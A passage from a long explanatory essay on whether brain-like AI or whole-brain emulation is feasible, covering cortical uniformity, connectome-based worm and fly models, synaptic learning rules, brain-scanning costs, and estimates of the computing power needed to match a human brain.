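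The higher visual areas of blind people often keep their usual functions. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* reports that an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, and that areas that usually locate things by sight help to locate sounds. This suggests that these circuits can work with any of the senses, but also that different areas do different things. A defender of the single unit could reply that every area runs the same algorithm and gets its speciality from its connections to the rest of the brain. Recordings of brain activity in blind people can't easily show whether that is true.

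Strokes in babies also test whether young cortex can take on any job. If it can, a baby who loses the usual language areas should be able to develop new ones almost anywhere. Some do learn to speak normally, but Makin and Krakauer note that language then relies on the matching areas in the other hemisphere, which already help with language in healthy people. Most babies who have strokes grow up with lasting disabilities.

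### How much do the areas differ?

Marcus and colleagues list many physical differences between cortical areas that share the same six-layered plan. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have up to 23 times more dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex than in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the tiny bumps where most excitatory signals arrive. The prefrontal cortex also has more connections that loop back on themselves and a different mix of inhibitory cells. Some synapses there grow stronger when they fire repeatedly, while most excitatory synapses in the cortex grow weaker. These features could help the prefrontal cortex hold information after the original signal has gone.

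It is hard to say how many of these differences an engineer would have to reproduce. Some could be settings of a single algorithm, such as how long a circuit retains its recent input. Others could mean that the areas run different algorithms.

Researchers can classify brain cells by which genes are active in them. In 2023 Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from the human brain into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups, and Yao and colleagues found about 5,300 groups in the mouse. These totals don't rule out a single cortical unit, because much of the variety lies outside the cortex, in older structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. When Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of human cortex the same year, they found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them, though in different proportions. The primary visual cortex differed most, with an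 enlarged layer 4 and some specialised inhibitory cells not found in the other areas.

The parts are fairly uniform across the cortex, so the next comparison is the wiring. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to.

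The team found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches run to each other. The rule held within layers, between layers and between visual areas. It also appeared in artificial networks that the team trained on a simple image task, and breaking these like-to-like connections hurt the networks' performance more than breaking random ones. People who believe the cortex has a common unit hope to find simple, general rules like this one.

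Other MICrONS results make the circuit look more intricate. Many inhibitory neurons target particular types of excitatory cell, and often particular parts of those cells, so a model in which they simply quieten whatever is nearby leaves out a lot of structure.

The map covers only visual areas of one mouse, so it can't show whether the prefrontal cortex follows the same rules. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a similar-sized piece of human temporal cortex, but without recordings of what its neurons had responded to. A fair test would need maps with recordings from several distant areas of cortex in the same species.

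### Ten computations instead of one

Marcus and his co-authors suggest a middle position, in which the cortex may have a set of reusable computations that different areas combine in different ways. They compare these computations to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their provisional table has ten entries, including recognising patterns, holding information in working memory, directing signals from one area to another, adjusting sensitivity, and putting events in order.

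One of the ten is variable binding, which means temporarily tying a value to a role, as when a listener works out that the dog is the subject of "the dog chased the cat". A brain must do this even with words it has never met in that role. Marcus and colleagues describe four proposals for how neurons manage it. In one, a pattern of activity acts like an address that points to where the value is stored. In another, the neurons for the role and the value fire in rhythm. Marcus and colleagues said that researchers still needed experiments to tell the proposals apart.

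The forecast of a quick jump looks quite different if researchers need ten discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that each computation takes an average of 20 years to work out, with the same chance of success at every moment. Then the chance of having a single one within 20 years is 63 per cent. If the ten discoveries are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is:

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

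That is 1 per cent, and the average wait for the last one is 59 years. On average, researchers would have about six of the ten after 20 years, and a machine built from those six might already be useful. Progress would then look more like a series of steps than one jump.

The example is probably too pessimistic, because making one discovery would help with others. A good account of how neurons direct signals might also explain binding. Engineers have also found their own versions of some of the ten, so a builder willing to use those could start with several of them.

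Recent AI also weakens one of the arguments for the middle view. Marcus and colleagues wrote in 2014 that uniform networks had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language. Today's language models do both, and most of them consist largely of one block, called a transformer layer, stacked many times. This shows that repetition is compatible with a wide range of abilities, though not that the cortex works the same way. The block also contains several operations, including one that directs information between words and one that adjusts the strength of signals, which loosely match two entries in the table. A cortical unit could likewise be repeated everywhere and still contain several computations, in which case understanding it would require discovering most of the list.

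In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggest that brain areas also differ in their learning goals, which change as a child grows. They think the brain learns by optimising, as artificial networks do. A region might first learn to find faces with a crude inherited rule, such as looking for two dots above a line, and later learn to read expressions. If so, a builder would need to know each area's goals even if the areas shared much of their learning machinery.

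### Could the unit be a single neuron?

If neither the column nor the circuit will do, the unit may be smaller. The neuron is an obvious candidate, since it has a clear boundary and every area of the cortex uses it. Artificial networks already contain a very simple version. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and applies a fixed function *f*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

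In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London studied how complex a single neuron's computation is. They fed many input patterns to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict when the cell would fire, to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed between five and eight layers to do this well. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let a branch of the cell respond strongly when several of its synapses are active together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

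The number of layers depends on the type of model used to imitate the neuron, so this result doesn't show that each neuron is as complicated as a deep network, though it is often read that way. Spieler and colleagues later designed an artificial neuron with several internal memories that decay at different speeds. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the deep network had used millions. A real neuron therefore does much more than compute a weighted sum, but what it does may still be simple enough to write down.

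The models in both studies imitated a simulation of a cell, so they inherited any mistakes in it. The simulated synapses also kept fixed strengths, so neither study could show how the cell learns. A neuron is easier to define than a larger unit, but it leaves more for the rest of the theory to explain. A good neuron model is less help to someone building brain-like AI than to someone copying a brain, because knowing exactly when a cell fires doesn't explain how billions of such cells come to understand a sentence.

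### What engineers have built

Several companies have tried to turn a proposed unit into working software, and their results are another way to judge the theory. Numenta, Hawkins's company, first developed hierarchical temporal memory, a method that learns sequences and predicts what comes next. It used this method in software it sold for detecting unusual behaviour in computer servers. Later it applied one observation about the cortex, that only a small share of neurons are active at once, to making ordinary neural networks run faster.

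Vicarious, whose co-founder Dileep George had earlier worked with Hawkins, had a more striking success. In 2017 it published a vision system modelled partly on the circuits of the visual cortex. The system solved about two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles in a test that many websites used to keep out bots. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat a leading deep network that had been trained on about 300 times as much data. This is good evidence that ideas from the cortex can help a machine learn from few examples. But the system was built for vision, and it never became a general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 and assigned most of its staff to robotics.

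In a 2025 evaluation by its developers, the Thousand Brains Project's prototype, Monty, learned 77 simulated household objects by moving a sensor over them. It learned quickly, recognised objects in new positions, and could add new ones without forgetting the old. Several learning modules sensing the same object could identify it faster than one alone by comparing their estimates, as the theory predicts.

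Recognising a mug requires far less than founding a company, so the most important test for the forecast is whether adding more modules produces new abilities, such as language or planning. Nobody has published a result showing that it does. None of the best-known AI models of 2026 came from these programmes. That could be because the units are wrong, or because their designers had much less money and computing power than the large AI companies.

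### Outside the cortex

The rest of the brain is built differently. The cerebellum is at least as regular as the cortex, but it repeats a different circuit, in which huge numbers of tiny granule cells send signals to large, flat Purkinje cells. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to choose actions and learn from reward, consist mostly of neurons that inhibit other neurons. The hypothalamus, which controls hunger, body temperature and many other drives, consists of small clusters of distinct cell types, each with its own function.

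Some of the computations on the list probably need structures outside the cortex, so someone building brain-like AI may not be able to ignore these differences. In one of the proposals for variable binding, the basal ganglia control which parts of the prefrontal cortex store or release information. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the thalamus may help direct signals between areas. A perfect model of the cortical unit alone might therefore lack the parts that control what it remembers and when it acts.

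## What is needed besides the unit

Premise 3 of the repeated-unit argument is that whatever else researchers need besides the unit is available or easy to get. Small animals are a fair test of this. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of one worm for forty years, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times more than the worm has. If a wiring diagram and a fair idea of how neurons behave were enough, somebody would have reproduced the worm on a computer by now.

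### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which let it crawl, search for food, avoid harm and learn which smells go with food. John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986. The work took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map has about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

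The best current model of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane). They then connected this network to a soft simulated body with 96 muscles, so that the worm's senses and movements affect each other. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed its synapses or gap junctions, it had trouble moving forward, so the wiring affects how it moves.

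The model does little else. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Zhao's team checked only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings. They also had no measurements of the synapses' strengths, so they used a program to search for strengths that made the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms. Other sets of strengths might have matched just as well.

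A connectome also leaves out signals that don't travel through synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. Activity often didn't spread as the wiring diagram would predict. One reason is that a neuron can release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells it has no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

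Another approach is to ignore the biology and train an artificial network to predict the worm's activity. Simeon and colleagues tried this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and their networks predicted well for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds each). Every doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If that trend continues, 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms, would cut the error about ninefold and let the networks predict nine times further ahead, which is about two minutes of the worm's two-week life.

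### Two models of the fly

The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the new fly connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The team took the effect of one neuron on another almost directly from the map:

strength from *i* to *j* = ± W × (number of synapses from *i* to *j*)

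The sign is plus if neuron *i* excites other cells and minus if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from earlier predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only number they had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

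With that one adjustment, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. Some were about which neurons would become active, and others were about whether silencing or stimulating a neuron would change a real fly's behaviour. This is a remarkable result for such a simple model, but most of the tests involved feeding and grooming, whose circuits researchers understood well. The model's neurons also don't fire until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active.

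Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system the same year. This part of the brain repeats nearly the same circuit in each column, so they could reconstruct a small region in detail and copy it across 721 columns. The wiring showed which types of cell connect, and data on gene activity suggested whether each connection excites or inhibits. Neither showed how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong a single synapse is. The team set those values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. After training, the model cells responded to movement in particular directions, as the matching cells in real flies do, although the team had not fitted them to recordings of those cells.

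The fly's visual system is good evidence for the repeated-unit argument, because the repeated column greatly reduced the measuring needed. But Lappalainen's method also relied on knowing what the circuit was for. Nobody can describe the function of the human prefrontal cortex precisely enough to train a copy of it in the same way.

### Eon's embodied fly

In 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a model of a fly's brain in a simulated body. Eon claims that its fly walks, grooms, feeds, navigates and responds to light without hand-coded behaviour or machine learning.

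The evidence on Eon's site is much weaker than the claim. The 91 per cent accuracy it advertises comes from Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body. The 139,255 neurons it lists are all in the brain, but the neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so something else has to turn the brain's commands into steps. Simulated flies could already walk, groom and follow scents under simpler controllers, so a film of a simulated fly walking can't show how much of the walking comes from the copied brain. A better test would be to scramble the wiring and see which behaviours break down.

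Eon also says it brought back the brain of a fly that had "lived a real life". To show that a copy preserves anything from that life, someone would have to teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and check whether the copy avoids the smell too. Eon describes no such experiment. Tests by outside groups would be especially useful because Shiu is a senior scientist at the company. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues disclose in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that Shiu also owns shares in it.

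### Why the field is short of data

Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report* with Zanichelli and three others. It was released as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026. Its main finding is that brain models need more measurements. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the team wrote that the main barrier "is not hardware or algorithms" but a lack of good experimental data.

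The report divides the work into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models from both. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Recording is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has yet individually recorded 95 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best attempts reached about half the neurons of a worm and 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish, which is a few millimetres long.

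Larger brains are much harder to record. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, twice a second. Following all of the mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second, the rate Schons assumes, would take 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future.

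A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus is trying to capture both the activity and the wiring of a single zebrafish larva's brain. They recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that the work took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million, and he expected the finished wiring map in 2026.

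When Immer and colleagues trained a network to predict this fish's brain activity, training it first on two other fish did not improve the results. This single result is weak evidence against the idea that pooling data from many individuals could produce a generic brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues were more successful with a simpler circuit. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish, including those that hold the eyes steady, and used the wiring to predict how strongly neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

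More data will help only if researchers collect the right kind. Very different settings of a neuron model can produce the same activity, so researchers may never find the correct settings just by watching a brain. They also have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes, as Randi's team did. Nobody yet knows which details a copy needs, including whether it needs neuropeptides or glia (brain cells that aren't neurons). Data is therefore scarce partly because researchers don't have enough theory to be sure what to measure.

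Zanichelli and colleagues hope to avoid the recording problem by learning, in small animals, how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour. They could then work out how neurons in larger brains behave from scans alone. The idea has some support, because Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

### Why fixed synapses are not enough

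BAAIWorm and Shiu's fly model both have fixed synapses. In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder expects an emulation with fixed synapses to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. Real brains change while they work, and researchers understand the slower changes least.

| What changes | Over what time | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
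| A neuron's voltage, in response to its inputs | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations |
| A synapse's strength, briefly, with use | Up to a few seconds | Simple models fit laboratory data well |
| A synapse's strength, lastingly | Minutes to hours | Rules fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Which synapses exist | Days to weeks | Poorly |

In 1953, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus of a patient named Henry Molaison. He could barely form new memories of events afterward, yet he held conversations and lived for another 55 years. But he could still learn new motor skills, and synapses in the rest of his brain went on changing. An emulation with fixed synapses would also lose this remaining capacity to learn, so his case doesn't show that a brain can manage without new learning.

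The best-known rule for lasting changes depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires Δt milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse between them grows stronger by:

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

Here *A* is the largest possible change, and τ is typically about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61 per cent of the maximum, and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives only 5 per cent. If the neurons fire in the opposite order, the synapse weakens. The rule is easy to program, but it doesn't account for how often the neurons fire or whether they fire in bursts. It also omits sleep, stress, hormones and the production of new proteins, which all affect what a brain retains.

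To find the full rules, researchers would have to examine the same synapses twice, perhaps a week apart, and know what happened to them in between. Electron and expansion microscopy, the two methods that can show all the synapses in a piece of tissue, require dead tissue, so researchers can examine each synapse only once. Other microscopes can follow synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but only a small sample near the brain's surface. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

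djbinder thinks an emulation would be very sensitive to mistakes in these rules. A change to a single building block of one enzyme can measurably alter how a person thinks, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory. The basic signalling between neurons seems sturdier, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The sedatives are a poor example, however, because they work by strengthening inhibitory signals between neurons. They show that small chemical changes matter, but not that learning rules are more delicate than signalling.

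The most direct way to find the rules is to grow neurons, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to see what has changed. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The number of measurements needed depends largely on how many kinds of neuron have their own rules.

Suppose each kind of cell has to be tested in 100 states, with 100 patterns of input, at 10 points in time. The 24 broad classes of cell in the human cortex would then need 2.4 million measurements, costing roughly $240 million. If all 3,313 subgroups of cell in the human brain follow different rules, they would need 331 million measurements, costing between $17 billion and $33 billion. A brain that reuses a few units would therefore be much cheaper to emulate, even for someone who wants to copy it without understanding it.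 djbinder also expects most of this to be a one-off cost, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

Builders of brain-like AI don't need the brain's exact rules, since any rule that learns as well will do.

### Scanning a human brain

Once researchers have the rules, they still have to read out the wiring of the brain they want to copy. djbinder allows about 100 bits for each synapse:

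1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes

That would fit on about a hundred large hard drives. The settings of the individual neurons add less than 1 per cent.

The allowance of 100 bits looks generous. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* describes measurements suggesting that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so recording the size takes another 4.7 bits. That leaves nearly 60 bits for the synapse's type and its position on the receiving neuron. The total could still grow if an emulation needs many molecular details to learn properly.

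The hard part is extracting those 2 petabytes of wiring data from the images. Zanichelli and colleagues' final estimate is that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, at least half a million times as much as the wiring data.

The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and can image up to about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, after allowing for downtime. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, so imaging it would take one machine about 80 years, or 20 machines about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

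Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. The leading version, LICONN, took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Faster light microscopes exist, but they don't yet have enough resolution. If engineers could combine their speed with LICONN's way of preparing tissue, the time would fall to about 16,000 years.

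| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, as LICONN does it now | 900,000 | No estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The cheapest option requires a microscope that nobody has built, and the cost rises if the tissue needs several rounds of staining. djbinder thinks a one-year scan would need 16,000 of these microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. Eon, which builds its own microscopes, says it scans one cubic millimetre of mouse brain a month. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take 100,000 years.

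After the imaging, someone has to check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in a small piece of human cortex. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working for a year. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool, reportedly makes this work 84 times faster, which would still leave nearly two million person-years. That would cost about $36 billion at the $10 an hour that some projects pay for outsourced checking. Schons expects AI to take over nearly all of this work in the coming years.

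E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make the tracing easier by labelling neurons with combinations of 18 proteins. Ideally, this gives 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, different labels. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so many of them would share a label, but software could usually tell them apart by their positions. In an early test, the labels made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

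Schons extrapolates from the mouse and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. His optimistic figure of tens of billions for a whole human emulation therefore depends on a large fall in prices.

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. Expansion microscopy can reveal particular proteins, up to about 20 with repeated staining. Either way, researchers have to decide what to look for before they start. If they later find that they missed an important molecule, they can't scan the same brain again, because the first scan destroyed it.

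### How much could the genome supply?

People building brain-like AI hope that a compact recipe and a lot of experience can replace a brain scan, as they do in a child.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which take up roughly 775 million bytes at two bits each, and Kurzweil's allowance for repetition makes that figure smaller still. The 2 petabytes of adult wiring are more than two million times the size of the whole genome. Nearly all the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from growth, chance and experience.

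The worm's genome, by contrast, can hold much more information than a description of its synapses would need. It has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes, while the worm's 6,200 or so synapses would take up only 78,000 bytes at 100 bits each. The genome therefore has room to specify each neuron separately, which the human genome is too small to do for a human brain. Because human brains, unlike worms, have to reuse their parts, the lack of a working worm simulation is weaker evidence against brain-like AI than it first seems. It is stronger evidence against emulation, which depends on measurements that worm researchers still lack.

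Even with a small genome, a brain can start out with built-in abilities. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals rely much less on learning than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and foals walk within hours of birth. Zador thinks the genome holds compressed rules for wiring up a brain that already works. To test the idea on artificial networks, he and his colleagues later compressed trained networks by several orders of magnitude. The new networks they generated from the compressed versions could perform nearly as well as the originals before any further training.

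If human babies start with something similar, builders will have to find it or invent a substitute. In 2010 Kurzweil suggested that the brain's share of the genome amounted to about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that the genome isn't a program for the brain. A gene specifies the parts of a protein, but physics determines how the protein folds and what it does in a cell, and development depends on millions of cells affecting one another. A programmer would have to supply all of that or find a way to do without it.

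Myers is right that nobody can read the design off the genome, so even a short recipe could take a long time to discover.

### A childhood's worth of data

Experience is the easiest thing for a builder to get. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language. An AI that learned as efficiently as a child would need a tiny fraction of the text that companies already have.

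Children also see, hear and touch, so comparing them with a language model on words alone understates how much data they receive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

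A child probably needs less visual data than LeCun's number suggests. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of it. In any case, video is plentiful, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues tested how much a machine could learn from one child's experience. They trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that a child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A small part of one child's experience was enough for a machine to learn some words without built-in knowledge of language, though matching words to pictures is much simpler than talking.

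A brain-like AI might need a body, real or simulated, so that it can act and see the results rather than only watch. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a patterned chamber. One kitten walked around and pulled the other along in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to judge depth and place its paws correctly, but the passenger didn't. Engineers can already give an AI a simple simulated body, which can run much faster than real time.

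An emulation also needs a body of some kind. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how closely that body must match the original. A copied dancer might lose skills tuned to the length and weight of particular limbs. But people keep their memories and personality after losing a limb, so a rough substitute might be enough.

### Drives and layout

Children are also born caring about certain things. Newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, and they cry when they are hungry. Byrnes's case for a simple core of intelligence relies on the cortex learning almost from scratch. He thinks that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way, and he assigns most of the inborn drives to the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A theory of the cortical unit would not explain those regions.

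Builders could replace many of these drives with goals they choose. AlphaZero needed no instincts, because winning was a clear enough goal. It is harder to write down a goal that makes a machine learn about everything. In 2018 Burda and colleagues gave programs a simple form of curiosity by rewarding them for encountering things they could not predict. When they put a television showing random pictures in a program's maze, the pictures distracted it and greatly slowed its exploration. Children are curious too, but static doesn't hold their attention in this way. If the difference between people and dolphins is an inborn interest in abstract relationships, as Bostrom suggested, that drive could be the most important thing machines lack.

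The builder also has to choose a layout, meaning which parts connect to which and when each one learns. The layout need not take much information to describe. A widely used map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas, so there are about 32,000 possible one-way connections between areas in the same half. At 10 bits per connection, the plan for that half would take about 40,000 bytes. Researchers can also borrow a rough version of the layout from tracing studies in monkeys and mice.

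Finding a layout that works could still take a long time. Suppose a builder faces 40 yes-or-no choices and each test takes a two-week training run, as Byrnes expects. If the choices can be tested separately, 40 runs are enough, which would take about a year and a half one after another. If each choice works only in combination with the others, there are about a trillion combinations to test. The number of runs needed is presumably somewhere in between, and builders can do many at once, but nobody knows how strongly the choices depend on one another.

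### Which route leaves more to discover?

Copying a brain requires more measurement but less discovery than building an intelligent machine. Once researchers have accurate neuron models and learning rules, they can copy the brain's layout, drives and memories from a scan without explaining any of them. Someone building a machine would still have to work out the layout and drives, even if they knew exactly what a cortical column computes.

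Building could still be faster than scanning a brain. Researchers might find a good design on their tenth training run, whereas preparing a human brain for scanning takes weeks however clever they are. But researchers can at least estimate the work of scanning in microscope-years. Nobody has a comparable estimate for finding the right drives and layout, so anyone who expects brain-like AI soon after the unit is understood is mostly guessing how long that search will take.

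## How much computing power it would take

Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain run from about 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), a trillionfold range. The range is so wide mainly because researchers are estimating different things. Building brain-like AI takes only enough power to do what the brain does, by any method that works, whereas copying a brain means running its parts, and the power required depends on how much detail those parts need. The world already has enough chips for millions of human-level machines if the lowest estimate is right, but not enough for one if the highest is.

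### Counting the brain's signals

Bostrom counted the signals that cross synapses. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse, and 5 bits in each signal:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ and thought the true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same signal.

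The firing rate is the weakest of Bostrom's four numbers. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and used an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 signal a second. With one signal a second and 170 trillion synapses, Bostrom's method gives 8.5 × 10¹⁴, about 1/300 of his answer.

Bostrom took his lower estimate from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started with the retina, which engineers could already imitate. The retina detects edges and movement, and Moravec judged from robot vision that a computer needs about a billion operations a second to do the same. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina is less efficient than the cortex. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight, because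 the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what it would take to reproduce everything the retina does.

Carlsmith relies more on counting signals. He assumes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

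The laws of physics help to set that upper figure. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than this. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though some of the experts he consulted were confident in it.

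In 2020, a chip that could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so enough hardware to reach Carlsmith's central figure would have cost roughly $100,000. But he assumed that the machine would have enough memory and the right software, and he warned that the software might be very hard to create.

### Byrnes's gaming PC

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from Carlsmith's method but reaches a lower estimate. Byrnes allows at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one operation for each. He then argues that a program using the brain's learning method directly might need 100 times less computing power than one that simulates neurons, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, a top gaming graphics card at the time.

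He gives a 75 per cent chance that one such card could run a machine with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This forecast is for about three years after people learn how to build such a machine, which gives them time to make it efficient.

An old games console shows why Byrnes expects such large savings in computing power. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and during the 1990s ordinary 25-megahertz PCs could play its games with software that got most of the details right. A programmer later struggled to reproduce the console perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console. This supports Byrnes's general point, but the people who wrote the faster software knew what the console's chips were for. Nobody knows that about the cortex, so builders can't yet tell which details they can leave out.

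Byrnes also has to fit a lifetime of knowledge into the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He originally thought that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He reasoned that a tenth of the cortex mostly holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, which would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, and he multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes. That is one bit for every thousand synapses. He thinks repetition partly explains why there are so few bits per synapse, since each small patch of visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, while an artificial network can learn this once and reuse it everywhere.

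In 2024 Byrnes conceded that the figure was uncertain and raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his overall forecast, but a mind of that size would no longer fit on the card. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell had already objected that tightly compressed memories take extra computing to use, and had estimated that training such a machine would take about 1,000 graphics chips.

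Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect human-level AI to need much more computing power. The median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after the first one, about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit.

### Running the parts

Copying a brain takes more computing power, because engineers have to simulate every detail they can't safely leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical activity along each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ if the model also includes the cell's chemistry.

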